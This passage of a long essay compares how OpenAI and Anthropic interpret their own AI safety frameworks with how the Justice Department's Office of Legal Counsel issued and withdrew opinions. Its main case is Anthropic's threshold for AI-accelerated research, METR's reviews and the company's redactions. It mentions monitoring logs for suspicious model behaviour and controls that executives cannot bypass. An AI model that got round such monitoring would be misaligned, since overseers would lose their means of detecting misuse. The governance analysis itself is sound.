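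OpenAI promises to keep a fuller record internally than it publishes. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI documents the reports the SAG receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, with limits for highly sensitive information. The framework gives them no right to the full reasoning, so an engineer might learn what the SAG recommended without learning how it interpreted the rule.

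For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It usually publishes this information in a system card, and can redact or summarise it. It does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation or to disclose whether leadership rejected it.

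System cards sometimes mention the group's conclusion. In April 2025, the card for the o3 and o4-mini models reported that the SAG had reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold. Readers could compare that conclusion with the published scores, but could not tell whether the members disagreed or how they interpreted "High". The GPT-5.3-Codex card is more informative about interpretation because it includes OpenAI's note on the misalignment safeguards, but it does not name whoever adopted the interpretation in that note.

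A company may also release a model without a system card. OpenAI did this with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. The framework promises disclosure for "major deployments" but does not define the term. OpenAI can therefore decide that a release is not a major deployment and publish no system card, which is where outsiders would look for an explanation.

### GPT-4 Turbo and a missing ruling

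An episode from 2023 shows why a written ruling matters even among senior colleagues. Keach Hagey described it in a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article adapted from her book *The Optimist*. Before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Sutskever gave directors complaints about him, supported largely by screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In one, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the joint safety board, which OpenAI had set up with Microsoft to review releases. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied having said this.

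This account comes from material collected by people who had lost confidence in Altman. He may have misrepresented the advice, misunderstood a conversation or heard something from another lawyer, and the reported exchange is not enough to establish which.

A short written ruling would have settled most of it. It would have identified the lawyer, the facts the lawyer had received and the reason for exempting GPT-4 Turbo. Murati could have read and disputed it. Instead, she had to ask the lawyer whether the advice existed. Oral advice from OLC carries a similar risk, because an official who repeats it can change its meaning, deliberately or not.

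The 2025 framework would help with a similar dispute today, because the SAG would decide whether the framework covered the model and OpenAI would document the ruling. But if an executive tells colleagues that a model is obviously exempt and nobody objects, the question may never reach the SAG, and there would be no decision to document.

### Could a company build up precedents?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish its interpretations of ambiguous terms as a body of precedent. SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks, but any individual interpretations they disclose are scattered across system cards, reports and changelogs.

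Anthropic has come closest with its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). An eighteenfold improvement in a year would not count as doubling in this sense.

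In July 2026, Anthropic also considered a harder case that had come up in discussion. AI tools might make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, while the overall rate stays constant or falls because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It published the question, answer and reasons in the changelog, much as a legal office would in a short opinion. Outsiders can now compare the company's November determination with that explanation.

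Still, this was an amendment to the policy, and Anthropic did not promise to treat its explanation as a precedent. It does not have to explain a later departure in the way Dellinger and colleagues wanted OLC to. Anthropic also gives no comparable worked example to show what "significantly" means in the weapons threshold, perhaps partly because a detailed example could help someone build a weapon.

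Precedent can also preserve an early mistake, because later decision-makers cite it, and a company that publishes a strict reading may regret it when the next model is better than expected. A company might also worry that prosecutors would use its published readings against it. But secrecy is a weak reason for withholding most of them, since the terms they interpret are already public. OpenAI could explain what makes a target "hardened" without revealing a software flaw, and could say how many such systems a model must defeat before they count as "many".

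## Who can correct a wrong reading

An organisation can stop using a bad interpretation without admitting that it was bad. Goldsmith replaced Yoo's theory of FISA in May 2004, but OLC did not formally disown the theory's central claim until January 2009, more than seven years after Yoo first made it. Over those years, courts, Congress and inspectors general all had some chance to correct OLC, with mixed success.

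### OLC's own withdrawals

A later head of OLC can most directly correct a wrong opinion, because the office can withdraw its own opinions. However, a withdrawal may change little in practice. In December 2004 Daniel Levin replaced the August 2002 interrogation opinion that Goldsmith had withdrawn, and rejected its very narrow definition of torture. But he added in a footnote that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and would reach the same conclusions under the new definition, so OLC still considered the CIA's techniques, including waterboarding, lawful.

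In a memo of 15 January 2009, five days before President Bush left office, Bradbury listed several claims about presidential power from OLC opinions of 2001 to 2003, including the claim that Congress could not regulate the detention and interrogation of enemy combatants. He wrote that these claims no longer reflected OLC's views and that nobody should treat them as authoritative. He added that he did not mean to suggest that the lawyers who wrote the opinions had breached professional standards.

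The President can correct OLC too, and much faster. On 22 January, his second full day in office, President Obama told officials not to rely on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between 11 September 2001 and his inauguration, unless the Attorney General gave further guidance. The order set aside sound interpretations along with unsound ones. On 15 April David Barron, OLC's acting head, withdrew four of the CIA opinions, one from August 2002 and three from May 2005, and the department published them the next day. His notice was very short and did not explain what was wrong with them. Later lawyers know that OLC no longer holds these views, but they have to work out for themselves where the arguments failed.

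A new head of OLC can also discard an opinion that was right. In May 2025 OLC disowned a 1938 Attorney General's opinion that a President could not abolish a national monument. Whichever opinion is correct, the change followed an election, as the withdrawals of April 2009 did, and a new administration will withdraw a wrong opinion only if it happens to dislike the result.

### Courts and Congress

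Courts can overrule OLC, but only if someone can bring a case. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that the NSA's interception of calls and emails was illegal, in a suit by journalists, academics and lawyers who believed the agency was listening to them. An appeals court threw the case out in 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had intercepted their own calls or emails, and the government's claim of state secrets prevented them from finding out.

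Al-Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, came closer because the government had accidentally sent its lawyers a classified document about the surveillance. The courts did not let the charity use the document, but it won in 2010 on public evidence. An appeals court reversed that judgment in 2012, ruling that Congress had not allowed suits for damages against the government under that part of FISA. No appeals court seems to have decided whether the surveillance that began in 2001 was lawful.

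Prisoners can show harm more easily. Salim Hamdan clearly had standing because he faced trial by military commission at Guantánamo. In his case, the Supreme Court held in 2006 that Common Article 3, a basic provision of the Geneva Conventions, protected al Qaeda prisoners. OLC had advised the opposite in 2002. But the Court left OLC to interpret what the provision required, and in July 2007 OLC concluded that six CIA techniques, including extended sleep deprivation, were compatible with it.

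Congress can respond to a bad reading by changing the text. In the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, it restated that FISA and the criminal wiretap laws were the exclusive means of electronic surveillance, and added that only an express statutory authorisation could create another. That ruled out Goldsmith's argument, which relied on the 2001 resolution on the use of force. But the same act gave legal immunity to telephone companies that had helped the NSA, ending dozens of lawsuits in which a court might have ruled on the original programme.

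An inspector general cannot withdraw an opinion or stop a programme. The Justice Department's inspector general described how Yoo's opinions had gone wrong in a 2009 report, two years after the programme ended. By statute, complaints that a department lawyer gave improper legal advice go instead to the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which answers to the Attorney General.

### The inquiry into Yoo and Bybee

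OPR opened an inquiry into the interrogation opinions in 2004. Investigators learned that most of Yoo's e-mails from the period were missing and unrecoverable. In its final report of July 2009, OPR concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by failing to give thorough, objective and candid advice, and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of the same duty. It wanted to refer both men to their state bars, which could have disciplined or disbarred them.

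David Margolis, the department's most senior career lawyer, rejected those findings in January 2010. OPR's own rules required it to identify a clear and unambiguous standard that the lawyers had broken, and he thought it had not done so. He agreed that the opinions had significant flaws. He considered misconduct a close question in Yoo's case but found "poor judgment" instead, and the department did not refer findings of poor judgment to state bars. Yoo remained a professor at Berkeley, and Bybee remained a judge on the appeals court.

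Margolis had a point, because OLC would have trouble hiring anyone to answer hard questions if lawyers could lose their licences for a bad argument. But limiting discipline to bad faith and recklessness means relying on faults that are difficult to prove from a document, and a sincere ideologue who omits the leading case may escape. The companies have no comparable process, since nobody licenses a Responsible Scaling Officer and misreading a voluntary policy breaches no professional code.

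### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best test so far of whether anyone can correct an AI company's interpretation of its own rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), there are two ways to meet it. The first is for the models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

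1. Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capability at double the earlier rate.
2. The new rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
3. It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power.
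4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's worked example uses a baseline of ninefold improvement per year. Progress at *f* times that rate gives a yearly improvement of 9 to the power *f*, so doubling the rate gives 81-fold. Progress at 1.4 times the baseline rate gives about 22-fold, 1.9 times gives about 65-fold, and 1.97 times gives about 76-fold.

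Anthropic reworded this threshold twice in 2026. It described the changes in version 3.1, on 2 April, as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that the changes to this threshold were partly substantive and said they brought the text closer to its underlying intent. In version 3.4, on 8 July, it excluded cases where help from AI only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress, because the trend might then continue without accelerating. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

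The second rewording took effect one week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it made the threshold harder to meet in at least one situation. That looks convenient for the company, but the board had to approve the change, the reason for it is sensible, and Anthropic announced four months later that it had met the threshold anyway.

In its Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic concluded that its research had sped up, but "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner notes that the company was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had causes other than AI, though it thought AI had since become a key factor in keeping up the pace. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), with noticeably less conviction than before, because the models scored too well on its best task-based tests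 for the tests to tell them apart.

The unpublished version was even less certain. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic still called it "plausible" that the true overall figure exceeded two.

### METR's two reports of 5 November

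METR, the testing organisation, had already disagreed with Anthropic about this risk in May 2026, when its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. So an outside comment can lead to a change in the text if the company is willing.

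For its next investigation, METR got much more access. Four of its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training, staff surveys, and about fifteen interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa adds that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

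METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that a narrower calculation, based on an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline, that interval corresponds to anything from a 27-fold to a roughly 470-fold improvement in a year. The scores are good evidence that progress has sped up, but not enough to establish whether it has doubled.

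The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess as about 80%. Staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, but the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast. This gap suggests either that staff overestimate the help or that most of it does not reach the final models. It is also a good reason for Anthropic to define the threshold by progress rather than productivity.

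METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), directly addressed the August finding. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold by then. It calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR also thought the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

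This fell short of a reversal, because METR disputed the level of confidence in the August finding more than the finding itself. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's report of about a hundred pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes forecasts for future models and, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose when a finding depended on something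 readers could not see.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could hand other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves more weight, because if automated research is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would undermine safety. But that reason only justifies withholding methods, so it doesn't obviously cover a forecast of how fast Anthropic's own models will improve, unless the forecast reveals those methods.

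Critics also questioned METR's independence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation, and that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. A reviewer that could lose its access by displeasing the company has some reason to be gentle. METR still published a conclusion that Anthropic had not publicly reached, less than two weeks before the company's shares began trading.

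### The determination of 10 November

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, variants of the same underlying model. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

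The next day Anthropic amended its share-offering document and announced that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, who quotes the filing, Anthropic made this determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The filing is compatible with the system card because it assesses the pace of the whole company rather than a single model.

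Anthropic had been moving towards this for two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The change began before METR's reports came out, but Anthropic had been working with METR since August and had to see a draft to redact it. METR may have persuaded the company, or both may have reached the same view from the same data.

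Anthropic did not withdraw its August finding. It announced a new determination based on expected rather than observed progress, and left open whether it had already met the threshold in July. OLC was franker in January 2009, when Bradbury wrote that the old claim about FISA lacked convincing reasoning. But Anthropic moved much faster, announcing its new determination less than three months after the August report.

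The company has not said who made the decision. Under the policy, Dario Amodei and the RSO, probably still Jared Kaplan, would have made or approved it. US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign a registration statement, so the board presumably knew.

### What the threshold now requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to attempt ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and systematically test how its models behave. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter and include security against the best-resourced states and controls that even the chief executive cannot get around. Anthropic does not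 commit to these measures.

In the filing, the company said only that it was "evaluating the implications". On 5 November, McCandlish had promised to publish within weeks Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stood against the policy. Searches found no such report.

Some of Anthropic's firmest duties apply to "highly capable" models, which its policy defines as models that the company concludes cross this threshold. Anthropic has concluded that its rate of progress crosses the threshold but says that its newest released model does not, so it is unclear whether any existing model is now highly capable under the policy.

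The next Risk Report is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. If no current model counts as highly capable, Anthropic could redact that report heavily without triggering the required external review, at a time when it believes its research is accelerating dramatically. The policy also requires a public analysis within thirty days if Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but this requirement may not apply to a determination about future models.

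A related commitment is broader because it covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It could probably avoid this duty by pointing to OpenAI, which is also automating its research. The RSO would have to judge each of these points.

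### Disagreements about facts and about meaning

Much of the argument over the threshold is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which would usually cause a one-off jump in scores. Allowing for that jump, he estimated a pace about 1.4 times the earlier one, well short of doubling. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the public scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic had not redacted. 80,000 Hours reports both arguments and considers Ord's point about the scores fair.

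Shlegeris is probably right about how METR reached its view, but the reply is frustrating for outsiders, who cannot test evidence they cannot see. More data would help settle the matter, since Ord's explanation becomes less likely if later models of ordinary size stay on the steeper line. Comparing other companies might also help. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data about itself in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. That does not refute METR, because the two companies may differ, but it is a reason to doubt that heavy use of AI in research automatically leads to a doubling.

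Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data, such as how to treat a figure of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement, "less than two", was literally accurate. But no measurement in this case is nearly precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's criticism is fair, especially as Anthropic had written in private that exceeding two was plausible.

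The baseline is also open to interpretation. METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with progress made without significant AI contributions, and its engineers were already using AI to write code in 2025. If that help counts as significant, the proper baseline is slower and the acceleration is larger than METR's estimate. If it doesn't, METR's period is about right. Someone also has to decide whether scores on well-specified tasks are enough to measure "aggregate capabilities", since progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

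The reading also depends on the word "expect". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote after the report that, on her reading of it and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same result by relying on its forecasts. It had good reason to use them, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, and a company that waited for the scores to prove a doubling would act too late.

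A threshold based on expectation is hard for outsiders to check, whether Anthropic finds that it has been met or that it hasn't. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when. This time its forecasts led it to the more cautious finding, which makes the secrecy easier to accept. In a later dispute, it could use equally secret forecasts to conclude that the acceleration had ended. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the whole arrangement rests on trust because the policy is flexible and Anthropic can change it at any time. That is slightly too strong, since Anthropic has to publish changes and give reasons, but it describes a threshold based on private forecasts rather well.

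### Outside reviewers, auditors and regulators

Inside Anthropic, the board can overrule a reading, and a future RSO can abandon it, much as a new head of OLC can abandon a predecessor's. Several people and institutions outside management can also examine the company's interpretations, but few can change them.

| Check | What it examines | Can it reverse a company's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| External review at the LTBT's request | All or part of a Risk Report | No, it can only record disagreement |
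| Annual procedural review of Anthropic | Whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Work inside the company | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, with an outside auditor | No, and nobody can enforce it in court |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Large developers' safety practices | Probably not directly |
| European Commission | Compliance with the EU's AI Act | Not for company policy, but it can restrict a model |
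| California Attorney General and courts | Compliance with the published framework and honesty about it | Yes, if a court has to interpret the framework |

A review requested by the LTBT is the most useful voluntary check in a dispute over meaning. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Under the RSP, reviewers assess the strength of Anthropic's reasoning and state whether they disagree with its main claims. They see the whole report or their assigned section, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they can criticise the company publicly if they reveal no confidential information. A reviewer could therefore write that the company had misread "highly capable" to avoid a duty.

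Anthropic would not have to accept that view. The trustees could take it to the directors they elect. The trust can also ask for a private review, and the public might then never hear of the criticism. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the trust has only five members, who are unlikely to examine the definition of a threshold unless someone tells them it matters.

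The annual review is much less useful for correcting a wrong reading. A third party checks whether Anthropic kept to its main procedural commitments, but Anthropic expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review. The reviewer can find that the company published a Risk Report two weeks late, but would find no procedural fault in a report that appeared on time and misread the threshold.

Embedded evaluators could notice a doubtful interpretation much earlier, because people who work in the building can hear about it before a release rather than read about it months later. The NSA's lawyers lacked roughly this kind of access in 2001. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access to its premises and researchers similar to that of employees. Anthropic likes to compare the arrangement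 to bank examination, but Mother Jones contrasts it with the stricter independence of bank examiners. Anthropic chooses whom to admit, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank cannot ask him to leave.

The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who thinks a company has misread its framework can report that to the board, but no court or regulator can enforce the auditor's conclusion because the commitments are voluntary.

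Illinois is due to require independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. These audits could correct a company's misreading of its own framework if auditors interpret the framework themselves, since they may then find a breach where the company saw none. Auditors who accept the company's interpretation will mostly just confirm that the company followed it.

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission has no authority to decide what Anthropic's RSP means, but it hardly needs that authority, because it applies the law's standard,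 which a company cannot satisfy by reading its policy narrowly. However, these powers are new, and the Commission will depend heavily on evidence from the developers.

If California's Attorney General sues a company under SB 53 for not following its framework, the judge has to decide what the framework requires, and owes no particular deference to the company's RSO or safety group. This is the nearest equivalent to a court overruling OLC, and it does not require a plaintiff who can show personal harm. But only the Attorney General can sue, and only over documents the statute covers.

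Congress could obtain more of the evidence by subpoena. thezvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should want METR's full report. A subpoena would let legislators see whether the company's forecasts support its determination, but it would not change what the threshold means.

Anthropic's share offering has created another group of possible plaintiffs. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact in a registration statement, generally without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that even a sincere opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Since Anthropic put its determination in such a document, a court could have to decide what "double the rate of progress" meant and what the company knew when it announced the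 finding. Unlike the people who sued over Stellar Wind, shareholders can prove their losses with a brokerage statement. But they would probably sue only after the share price had fallen, and a judgment would compensate them for their losses without requiring Anthropic to change its interpretation.
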